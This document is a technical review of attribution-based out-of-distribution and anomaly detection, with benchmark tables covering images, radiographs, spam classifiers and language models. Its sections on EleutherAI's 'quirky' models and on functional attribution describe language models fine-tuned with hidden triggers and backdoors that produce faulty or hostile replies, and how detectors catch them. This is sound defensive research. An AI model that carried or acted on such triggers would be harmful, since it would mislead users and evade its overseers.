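In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a diffusion model, a very flexible density model used in many image generators. They computed likelihoods from it with a continuous version of the flow formula.

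A density model trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. When it was trained on the features of a ResNet-18 instead, CIFAR-10 images got the higher likelihood. Pixel likelihoods depend heavily on colour, texture and background. Raw IG maps may have the same problem, because they have as many values as the image and the factor x − x′ can reproduce the image's patterns in them. This is another reason to pool them first.

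On ImageNet, Ding and colleagues compared the diffusion model with simpler detectors that used the same features. The table gives average AUROC over four OOD datasets. The diffusion model in the last column also takes the predicted class as input.

| Classifier | Mahalanobis | KNN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 96.0% | 92.5% | 96.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
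| DeiT (transformer) | 85.0% | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | 88.3% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| BiT (convolutional) | 86.6% | 85.2% | 82.8% |

The diffusion model did best only on ViT, and by less than half a point. Ding and colleagues suggest that it did worse on convolutional networks because they have more features, which are skewed after a ReLU. Attribution shares are also skewed. Compute is not an obstacle, since training took 12 minutes on one GPU and the model then scored 1,500 feature vectors per second.

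The choice of features mattered more than the choice of density model. In a test with images of healthy tissue as ID and tumours as OOD, the three detectors reached AUROCs of 88% to 89% with features from one network trained on pathology images, but about 61% with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

Ding and colleagues also varied the size and training of the diffusion model they fitted to DINOv2 features. Versions that gave held-out ID images a higher likelihood also detected OOD images better. A good fit does not guarantee good detection, as the example of Li and colleagues showed, but this result is useful to a builder without OOD examples, who can choose between density models only by how well they fit ID data. The result covers one network's features, and nobody in this group tested it on attributions.

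### What attributions add once the features are known

Let h be the features and a the attributions. The probability of seeing both is the probability of the features times the probability of the attributions given those features, so

log p(h, a) = log p(h) + log p(a | h)

A detector that uses only features already estimates the first term. Attributions add the second term, which is low when they are unusual for an input with these features, even if they would be ordinary for another input.

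An example with one feature, h, and one attribution, a, shows how large this term can be. Among ID inputs, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A new input has h = 1 and a = −1. Taken alone, each value is one standard deviation from its mean, so its squared distance is 1. About a third of ID inputs lie at least that far out.

Together the values are much more unusual, because a high h normally comes with a high a. For two variables with unit variance and correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

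(h² − 2ρha + a²) / (1 − ρ²) = (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10

Fewer than 1% of ID inputs have a joint squared distance this large. The distance splits into a feature term and an attribution term, as the log-probability does. The feature contributes h² = 1. Given h = 1, the attribution has mean ρh = 0.8 and variance 1 − ρ² = 0.36, so it contributes (−1 − 0.8)² / 0.36 = 9.

The same split holds for vectors. In a joint Gaussian model, a linear regression predicts the attributions from the features, and the second term measures how far the actual attributions are from that prediction.

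### One joint model or two separate scores

A simpler detector fits one model to the features and another to the attributions, then adds their scores. This assumes that features and attributions are independent. The next table compares the two approaches in the example, where a larger distance is more suspicious.

| Input (h, a) | Sum of separate squared distances | Joint squared distance |
|---|---|---|
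| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 10 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4.4 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs | 7.1 | 6.0 |

The sum cannot distinguish the first two inputs and accepts both, but it flags (2, 2). The joint model flags (1, −1) but accepts (2, 2), because two high values that agree are normal under a strong correlation. The joint model is better at catching attributions that do not match the features, and the sum is better when both are unusual in the expected direction.

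The joint model also has to estimate the covariances between features and attributions, which number about 199,000 for 2,048 features and 97 pooled attributions. If there are too few examples to estimate them well, the second term will mostly reflect estimation error.

A long feature vector can also hide an anomaly in a short attribution vector. If the model is correct, the squared distance of an ID input has a standard deviation of about √(2d), where d is the number of values. This is 14 for 97 attributions and 65 for all 2,145 values. Suppose an anomaly raises the second term by 40 and leaves the first unchanged. The increase is almost three standard deviations of the second term, but only 0.6 standard deviations of the total. KNN has the same problem, because attributions make up less than 5% of the squared distance if every value has the same variance.

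The builder can avoid this by giving each of the two terms its own threshold. If each threshold rejects 2.5% of ID inputs, the two together reject at most 5%. Alternatively, the builder can divide each term by its standard deviation on ID data before adding them. Both options keep the conditional term, so the detector does not treat features and attributions as independent.

### Why the term disappears at the last layer

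For the last hidden layer with a linear head and a zero baseline, each attribution is its feature times a fixed class weight. Among inputs with the same predicted class, the features therefore determine the attributions exactly. The distance from the prediction and the conditional variance are both zero, so their ratio is 0/0.

Suppose an attribution a always equals 2h, where the feature h has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so it has no inverse. Software often avoids this problem by adding a small number to the diagonal. With 0.001 added, the program runs without an error, but at h = 1, including a increases the squared Mahalanobis distance by only 0.0008.

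However, the term can be nonzero even if the attributions contain no new information. For example, dividing the attributions by their total makes them a nonlinear function of the features. The features still determine them, but a linear regression cannot predict them exactly, so the term in the Gaussian model is nonzero. The same happens if one covariance matrix covers all classes, because the weights change with the predicted class. Such a term can still help a simple detector, but only by transforming the features.

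Attributions at the input layer can contain information that the features don't, because inputs with identical features can have different attributions. The most direct test would be to fit a density model to the IG maps of an ordinary classifier, with and without its features. Three groups have run similar experiments, but none has run this one.

### EleutherAI: attributions and activations in language models

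EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the closest comparison in 2024. It fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from a second set, such as Bob. The detector had to flag prompts with names from the second set.

The researchers fitted each density model only to easy questions with Alice-like names. They tested it on hard questions with new names, some Alice-like and some not, so even the normal test inputs differed somewhat from the fitting data. As in OOD image detection, the method fits a density to normal inputs and flags the rest.

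The attributions came from attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if one part of the network had a different activation. Here the parts were attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and the output S was the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". If o is the head's activation and o′ its average activation, the estimate is

(o − o′)ᵀ ∂S/∂o

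with the gradient taken at the actual input. IG for the same head, with o′ as the baseline and the attributions summed over the head, replaces this gradient with its average along the line from o′ to o. Attribution patching is therefore IG with a single step at α = 1. The two agree when the output is linear between o′ and o, but patching, like any single gradient, misses contributions where the output has levelled off.

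EleutherAI fitted Mahalanobis distances to each layer's activations and attributions, and combined the scores across layers. The table gives AUROC. The tasks in the datasets are to decide whether one sentence follows from another (NLI), which hemisphere a city is in, and whether a text is positive. The last column is the average AUROC over the nine datasets with results for all four detectors.

| Detector input | NLI | Hemisphere | Sentiment | Average |
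|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 56.8% | 98.8% | 68.7% | 87.1% |
| Attributions | 90.8% | 66.6% | 40.4% | 79.0% |
| Both in one vector | 46.8% | 99.7% | 58.6% | 85.0% |
| Average of the two scores | 90.9% | 85.1% | 43.5% | 83.0% |

On NLI, attributions detected a difference that activations almost entirely missed. But neither way of combining them beat activations on average. The joint vector did not detect the difference on NLI at all, probably largely because each layer of Mistral 7B has 4,096 activations but only 32 heads, so the activations dilute the attributions. Averaging the scores still detected the difference on NLI but lowered the AUROC on the hemisphere questions by almost 14 points. EleutherAI did not try a separate threshold for the conditional term.

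The comparison between activations and attributions depended on the density model. With LOF instead of Mahalanobis distance, activations averaged an AUROC of 84.6% on the same nine datasets, and attributions averaged 83.6%. Reducing the activations to their main principal components raised their Mahalanobis AUROC on NLI from 56.8% to 67.3% but lowered it on the hemisphere questions from 98.8% to 75.4%.

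EleutherAI also ran a small test on image classifiers, with adversarial images as the anomalies. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of about 80% on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but was no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist attacks. With attribution patching, the AUROC varied greatly between layers on the standard classifier and was slightly above chance at most layers on the robust one.

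*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended the work to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average AUROC.

| Model | Activations, Mahalanobis | Activations, LOF | Attributions, Mahalanobis | Attributions, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81.6% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 63.9% | 73.0% |

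Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored more than five points lower than in the 2024 results, enough to put attributions slightly ahead. Differences of a few points on Mistral are therefore weak evidence that either attributions or activations work better. On Llama, activations did better with both density models.

Johnston and colleagues describe activations and attributions as somewhat independent signals. They compared detectors by their AUROCs on each dataset at each layer, and found a correlation of 0.60 between an activation detector and an attribution detector, compared with 0.97 between two activation detectors. This shows that the two kinds of detector succeed on partly different tasks, but not that they catch different inputs within a task. In several cases, activations were at chance while attributions did modestly better, and the reverse was much rarer. Simply combining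 the two still didn't improve detection.

The Llama experiments also tested a normalizing flow. Scoring activations by the flow's own density gave an average AUROC of only 58.1%. Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output gave 73.7%, almost the same as on the raw activations. EleutherAI had trained the flow on Llama before fine-tuning, and suggests that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts shifted the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. If fine-tuning was the cause, a density model would need refitting whenever the classifier changes.

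In the same update, EleutherAI reports that attribution-based detectors did substantially better than activation-based ones on Llama's sentiment questions, but not in most cases. It found the overall results discouraging and made the work a lower priority.

### Parameter gradients after dimension reduction

Earlier work had used distances between gradients as OOD scores for image classifiers. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used gradients with respect to the network's weights. Its method keeps the direction of these gradients as well as their overall size, whereas GradNorm keeps only the size.

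It starts from the negative of the energy score, whose gradient does not require a true label:

∇E = −Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

This is the negative of the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. The program standardises each entry using the training data, then projects the result onto a small number of directions, because a modern network has millions of weights. These directions are either principal components or the average gradients of each class, which take less computation. On a ten-class dataset, reconstructing test gradients from the ten class averages gave a relative error of 68%, compared with 8% for 200 principal components.

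Weight gradients mix attribution gradients with activations, so the results do not show how much each contributes. Wu and colleagues passed the reduced gradients to existing detectors and compared these detectors with their usual versions on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives average AUROC.

| Detector | Usual version | With reduced gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.82% | 91.87% |
| Energy | 87.05% | 93.09% |
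| ReAct | 93.30% | 95.45% |
| KNN | 85.26% | 88.10% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.09% | 49.31% |

The same gradients gave good detection with KNN and none with Mahalanobis distance. Someone who tried only Mahalanobis distance would have concluded that the gradients contained no useful signal. The largest gains in the table came from MSP and energy, for which Wu and colleagues trained an extra linear network on the reduced gradients. Some of those gains may come from the extra network rather than the gradients.

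An ensemble of features and gradients reached 96.12%, the best result and 2.82 points above the best usual detector. But ReAct with reduced gradients was already 2.15 points above that detector, so adding the features back contributed little on this measure.

### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses "attribution" in a different sense. Its detector measures how far a set of trusted inputs can account for the network's behaviour on a new one, rather than dividing an output among input components or hidden units. The method is a kind of influence function, which estimates how training on one example affects the output for another.

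The program makes many copies of the network and adds noise to each copy's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. It records each copy's loss on every input, using the original network's prediction as the label. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score is suspicious.

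Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four copies. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted input, so it looks normal. Another new input with losses of 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 has a correlation of −0.71 with the trusted input, so it looks suspicious.

For OOD detection, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure of how far all the class probabilities moved. They used 1,000 trusted images and OpenOOD's test procedure. The online version scores each input as it arrives, while the offline version also uses similarities among all the test inputs. The table gives AUROC.

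| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 86.5% | 90.4% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Functional attribution, offline | 85.2% | 93.9% | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% |

The online version did worse than KNN in all four settings and worse than MSP in three. The offline version was best on far-OOD images, but it needs a batch of test inputs before it can score any of them, so it cannot reject inputs as they arrive. The online version took about 120 ms per image with 2,000 altered copies. In a test on backdoors, using 250 copies was almost as accurate and took about 15 ms.

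The method did much better on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a network. In one test, a language model gave a fixed hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 55.4% for Mahalanobis distance on activations. With only 50 trusted images, one version still had an AUROC of 98.8% on a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier. The trusted images have to be clean, though, because that version's AUROC fell from 99.7% to 87.8% when 5% of them contained the same trigger as the test images.

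Keenan and colleagues also tested language models like EleutherAI's on addition problems and separated the two characters perfectly. That task was easier because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. They see functional attribution as a complement to activation-based detectors, and suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then using functional attribution to confirm its alarms. They leave for future work how independent the two signals are and whether an ensemble detects more than either one alone.

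## Testing whether attributions improve on confidence and features

An attribution-based detector can have a high AUROC and still add nothing, because confidence or features may already flag the same inputs. The test should therefore measure how much detection improves when attributions are added to confidence and features.

### The basic comparison

The builder fits the same kind of detector three times, on the same ID inputs:

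- **Baseline:** confidence and features.
- **Attributions only.**
- **Combined:** confidence, features and attributions.

All three versions need the same density model, normalisation and number of settings tried. The added value is the combined detector's AUROC minus the baseline's.

If the combined version doesn't beat the baseline, the attributions-only version helps to explain why. If the attributions-only version performs at chance, the attributions probably contain no signal that this type of detector can use. If it performs well, either the attributions repeat what the features already show or the combined detector fails to use what they add. EleutherAI's joint vector failed to use them on one task, so the builder should also try a separate threshold for the attributions before concluding that they add nothing.

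Far-OOD, near-OOD and misclassified inputs each need their own result, because pooling them can hide a gain or loss on one kind of input. Suppose a test set has 9,000 far-OOD images, on which the baseline has an AUROC of 99%, and 1,000 near-OOD images, on which it has 75%. If attributions raise the near-OOD AUROC to 80% and leave the far-OOD AUROC unchanged, the pooled AUROC rises only from 96.6% to 97.1%.

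### Four controls

Attributions can improve on the baseline for reasons unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer. Each control tests for this by replacing the attributions with something else and repeating the comparison.

| Control | Replacement for the attributions | If the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Attributions of another input with the same predicted class | The match between attributions and features did not matter |
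| Random weights | Attributions from an untrained network | The detector was using the image, not what the classifier learned |
| Equal dimension | The same number of activations from an earlier layer | Extra numbers of another kind work as well |
| Equal computing budget | A small ensemble, or the classifier's answers on altered copies | The computation was better spent elsewhere |

**Shuffling** attributions separately among ID inputs and among OOD inputs leaves OOD inputs with OOD attributions. This preserves any gain from attributions that are unusual in themselves but removes any gain from attributions that don't fit the features. In the earlier example, shuffling and refitting reduces the correlation from 0.8 to about zero and the squared distance of the input (1, −1) from 10 to about 2. If the builder instead shuffles attributions across ID and OOD inputs together, both kinds of gain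 should disappear, and any remaining gain comes from the predicted class or a programming error.

Computing attributions with **random weights** is an especially important test for integrated gradients (IG), because IG maps can merely trace the image. The test keeps the trained network's features, confidence and predicted class, so that only the attributions change. If the random-weight attributions still improve detection, the gain may be useful, but pooled pixel values might provide it without gradients.

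Giving the baseline an **equal computing budget** makes the test demanding, since IG takes as much computation as hundreds of forward passes. In the skin-lesion tests of Anthony and colleagues, averaging five ResNet18 networks raised the AUROC of MSP by 3 to 4 points on both ink marks and colour charts. The ensemble takes only five forward passes per input, but the builder has to train four more networks. If that is impossible, the builder can run the existing classifier on several hundred altered copies of the input.

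### Why small gains need paired tests

An AUROC from a finite test set is an estimate. With n ID and n OOD inputs and an AUROC of A, the Hanley–McNeil approximation for its standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.90 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. If two detectors run on different test sets of this size, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of 1.0 point, so a gain of one point could easily be chance.

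Running both detectors on the same inputs removes much of this noise, because a test set with unusually hard inputs lowers both AUROCs. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.9, this is 0.32 points, so a one-point gain is more than three standard errors from zero. Without pairing, the builder would need ten times as many inputs for the same precision.

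Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for the difference between the two AUROCs without estimating r. A program draws a random sample of the test inputs with replacement, computes both AUROCs on that sample, and records the difference. It repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. If several images come from one patient or video, the program should draw whole patients or videos.

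Training seeds need pairing too. The next table shows made-up AUROCs for five networks that differ only in their random seed.

| Seed | Baseline | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 88.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 89.1% | 90.2% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 91.7% | 92.4% | 0.7 |

The average gain is 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.17 points, and it is positive for every seed. A paired t-test gives p = 0.006. If the columns are treated as two unrelated groups instead, they differ by only about one standard error. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.06 with five seeds, so it needs at least six to reach the 0.05 level.

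Neither calculation corrects for trying many versions. If a builder tests 20 combinations of baseline image, layer and score that have no real effect, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The builder can avoid this by choosing one version in advance or on separate data.

### Chest radiographs at new hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied much of this design to misclassified inputs. They trained two classifiers, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

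For each radiograph, a classifier decided whether each of up to twelve findings was present, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Each classifier made 303,768 of these decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings a classifier reported were false positives, depending on the classifier and site. The detector's main task was to tell these from the true positives.

The attribution score, which they call anatomical enrichment, measures concentration on the chest:

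E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. Evenly spread attribution gives an E of 1. Dividing by the area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change the raw share of attribution.

For every decision, they computed E from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the channels of a late layer. For up to 500 radiographs per site, they also used LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of a radiograph with some regions masked. They estimated the SHAP values with expected gradients.

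Before the analysis, they wrote down three hypotheses about reported findings:

- **H1.** Attributions for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- **H2.** Attributions are more concentrated on the chest for true positives than for false positives.
- **H3.** Adding E to confidence improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

**H1 held for only one classifier.** For DenseNet-121, concentration fell significantly for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. For ViT-B/16, it rose in some cases and fell in others. A monitor could therefore use the attributions to detect a change of hospital, but not to determine whether the decisions have become less reliable.

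H2 mostly failed. With DenseNet-121, E separated true from false positives with an AUROC of 48.4% at the training hospital, 48.7% at Stanford and 61.8% in Hanoi. With ViT-B/16, its AUROC was between 52% and 54%. The distance of the logit from the decision threshold, a measure of confidence, had AUROCs of 61% to 69%.

Even the Hanoi result partly reflects which findings the classifier reported there. Suppose reports of an enlarged heart have high concentration and are usually right, while reports of another finding have low concentration and are usually wrong. Concentration then separates right from wrong reports overall, although it may not do so within either finding. Within single findings in Hanoi, the median AUROC of E was only 53%.

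**H3 failed.** The baseline was a logistic regression that used two measures of confidence, which were the distance from the threshold and how well the classifier's answers on the radiograph and its mirror image agreed. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the NIH test patients, with and without the Grad-CAM version of E, and tested it on the other half and at the new sites.

| Classifier and site | Confidence | Confidence and E | Change in points (95% interval) |
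|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 64.6% | 64.8% | +0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 62.5% | 61.6% | −0.9 (−2.1 to 0.4) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 66.9% | 64.6% | −2.3 (−3.2 to −1.6) |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 66.1% | 66.1% | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 66.4% | 66.8% | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.0) |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 67.6% | 67.8% | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |

The intervals exclude any gain above 1.1 points. They are this narrow because the comparisons are paired. DenseNet-121 reported only 480 findings at Stanford, so each AUROC there has a standard error of about 2.6 points by the approximation above, but the interval for the change corresponds to a standard error of about 0.6 points.

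The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relation between map concentration and error was reversed there. At the training hospital, predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given confidence, so the regression gave E a small negative weight (−0.07). Refitting the regression with Hanoi labels gave a weight of +0.35, but the AUROC still rose by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 2.4.

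For reported findings, E was almost uncorrelated with confidence, so it did contain information that confidence lacked, and redundancy can't explain the failure. But that information had little to do with whether the answer was right. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false positive also rests on strong evidence, and that this evidence lies in the chest, just as it does for a true positive.

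The result was slightly better for missed findings. Refitting with local labels raised AUROC by 3.0 points for DenseNet-121 and 5.2 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford, and by 2.4 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. These analyses were not in the original plan, and Chapagai and colleagues think the labelled cases would be better used to readjust the classifier's thresholds.

They also replaced the classification head's weights with random ones. This cut the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for ViT-B/16, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned.

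The study tested only one summary of each map and one trained network of each type, and it did not test a detector based on features. It tested the SHAP maps, the closest to integrated gradients, only on their own, and their AUROC for DenseNet-121 was 45.4% at NIH and 55.6% in Hanoi. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain mistakes, so some "false positives" there may be real findings. But the labels in Stanford and Hanoi came from panels of radiologists, and attributions did no better there.

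### X-MAP: comparing the topics behind a spam verdict

A score based on where attributions usually fall might do better than one fixed region. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, built such a score for classifiers that separate spam and phishing messages from legitimate ones. The classifiers were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and naïve Bayes. Their input components were 10,000 word and phrase frequencies and 17 simple counts, such as the number of digits. X-MAP works in four steps:

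1. Compute SHAP values for each message, and separate those that count towards spam from those that count against it.
2. Keep the 200 most important components and group them into ten topics by matrix factorisation, which finds components that tend to contribute together.
3. Average the topic shares over correctly classified spam, and separately over correctly classified legitimate messages. These averages are the two profiles.
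4. Compare a new message's topic shares with the profile for its predicted class. A large Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, marks the message as probably misclassified.

Among text messages classified by logistic regression, the average divergence was 0.21 for correctly identified spam and 0.55 for legitimate messages misclassified as spam.

Zhang and colleagues compared X-MAP with DOCTOR, ODIN and REL-U, three detectors that use only the classifier's output. With two classes, a single probability determines the whole output, and all three detectors gave identical results. The comparison therefore had effectively one baseline, which amounts to confidence.

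X-MAP beat the confidence baseline on messages that the logistic regression labelled spam, where its best version had an AUROC of 97.6%. Confidence did better in the other five comparisons.

| Classifier | Predicted class | Best of eight X-MAP versions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Legitimate | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Support vector machine | Spam | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Support vector machine | Legitimate | 80.3% | 90.3% |
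| Naïve Bayes | Spam | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Naïve Bayes | Legitimate | 72.8% | 86.4% |

Choosing the best of eight versions after seeing the results also favours X-MAP.

The closest Zhang and colleagues came to fitting one detector to both scores was a "repair layer". Confidence first rejects enough messages to catch 95% of the classifier's errors, and X-MAP then re-accepts the rejected messages whose topics look normal. The table shows results for the version that uses the topic shares directly. The last column is calculated from their counts.

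| Classifier | Correct answers recovered | Errors let back in | Errors still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 903 (94%) | 78 (15%) | about 80% |
| Support vector machine | 2,631 (86%) | 100 (53%) | about 44% |
| Naïve Bayes | 3,038 (95%) | 214 (76%) | about 23% |

Loosening the confidence threshold also recovers correct answers and accepts more errors. A fair test would compare the repair layer with a threshold that still catches 80%, 44% or 23% of errors, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The repair layer may be worthwhile for logistic regression, but these figures can't show it.

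The experiment also doesn't compare X-MAP with a method that uses the words themselves. For a linear classifier, the usual SHAP value of a component is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. IG gives the same result when its baseline is the average message. The same topic comparison on weighted word frequencies might therefore work as well. X-MAP's other advantage is that it can show a reviewer which topics are unusual, which AUROC doesn't measure.

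### Cues that were already in the training data

A density model fitted to ID attributions treats any attribution pattern that is common in the training data as normal, even if it comes from the classifier relying on an irrelevant feature. Suppose every radiograph of a young child in the training data has a hospital tag, and the classifier has learned to use the tag to predict the class. It then labels a teenager's radiograph with the same tag "young child", with attributions concentrated on the tag. The detector doesn't flag the radiograph because this pattern is typical of that class.

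Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built classifiers with this kind of fault. They added a visual cue (a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class so that the network learned to rely on it. They checked this by adding the cue to images of other classes, and kept networks whose predictions switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time.

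They then compared attribution maps using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives their results for integrated gradients and the tag.

| Comparison | Hand radiographs | Knee radiographs | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: map of a faulty network and the tag's position | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Tagged images: map of a normal network and the tag's position | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
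| Untagged images: map of a faulty network and map of a normal one | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but on dog photographs they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network did not. So if a detector flags an input because its attributions fall on a strange object, that is weak evidence that the object influenced the answer. With the blurred background, none of the four attribution methods tested reliably showed the fault.

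Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that someone who sees only untagged images would not discover the fault. The numbers alone don't establish this, because a similarity of 0.35 is weak on their scale, which means the maps do differ. The comparison also lacks a measure of how much the maps of two normal networks differ from each other.

Their experiment supports the conclusion more directly. They asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw SmoothGrad attribution maps gave the faulty classifier a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about spurious cues. Only participants who had both a warning and a different tool, which tests for named concepts, clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. Participants did not see IG maps, and the study did not include an automatic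 detector, but a detector fitted to the faulty network's normal behaviour should be even less likely to flag the cue.

### Anomalies that look unlike the object of interest

An unfamiliar object can also escape detection because it looks nothing like what the classifier examines. Anthony and colleagues call this the invisible gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often missed someone in a black gorilla suit. Most of the 40 detectors tested were better at detecting ink and colour charts when these were closer in colour to skin lesions.

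The clearest evidence comes from chest radiographs, where the heart is bright. Anthony and colleagues added a small square to the image and found it easier to detect with Mahalanobis distance when it was bright. After they darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

AUROC fell most for feature-based detectors. On skin images with a ResNet18, their average AUROC was 7.1 points lower for objects of other colours than for lesion-coloured ones, compared with 1.5 points lower for detectors based mainly on the classifier's output. This is probably because features of ID images already vary a lot along the directions that encode colour, so an unusual colour adds relatively little to the Mahalanobis distance.

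Attribution-based detectors also lost points. GAIA-A lost 3.2 on average, about twice as much as the typical output-based detector. PCX, which compares the attributions of hidden units with typical patterns for the class, lost 5.8. PCX is similar to the density models on attributions described earlier, so the table compares it with Mahalanobis distance on features.

| Network | Detector | Ink, similar colour | Ink, other colours | Chart, similar colour | Chart, other colours |
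|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | PCX | 75.6% | 64.8% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| ResNet18 | Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| VGG16 | PCX | 78.3% | 63.2% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| VGG16 | Mahalanobis | 80.0% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | PCX | 60.5% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 55.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | Mahalanobis | 79.5% | 69.4% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

PCX nearly matched Mahalanobis distance on ResNet18, clearly beat it on VGG16 for ink of other colours, and was far behind on the transformer. Each figure is for the best layer, chosen using the OOD images, and more layers were tried for Mahalanobis distance. Nobody combined PCX with features here, so we don't know whether it adds anything to them, even where it did well.

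The ink results also illustrate the two sources of uncertainty. Only 22 images had red ink, the one colour that counted as similar, so the AUROC on them has a standard error of about 6 points. Anthony and colleagues report a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the difference between red and green ink with Mahalanobis distance, using a paired test over 25 networks. But all 25 networks were evaluated on the same 22 red and 22 green images, so the test shows that the result would hold after retraining but doesn't show that it would hold for other images with red ink.

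The chart results come from about 950 lesion-coloured and 1,200 other images, and show much smaller differences. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts to rule out the effects of other differences between the images. Turning lesion-coloured charts black lowered PCX's AUROC from 95.2% to 88.7% and GAIA-A's from 50.6% to 46.7%. Giving the other charts a lesion colour raised GAIA-A's AUROC by 2.9 points but lowered PCX's by 1.6, so colour similarity can't be the whole explanation for PCX.

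A partial remedy for Mahalanobis distance is to remove the five directions in feature space that best distinguish lesion-coloured objects from others. This raised its AUROC on ink of other colours from 63.6% to 75.8% without lowering it on red ink. But finding those directions requires OOD examples, and removing them made another feature-based detector, XOOD-M, worse. Anthony and colleagues note that removing them would not affect PCX because of how PCX works.

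Attributions may improve detection of anomalies that resemble the object of interest but not of those that don't, or the reverse. A test set for measuring whether they improve on confidence and features should therefore include both kinds.

### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

- **Baseline.** Look for the combined detector against confidence and features together. A win over MSP alone leaves open whether features would have done as well.
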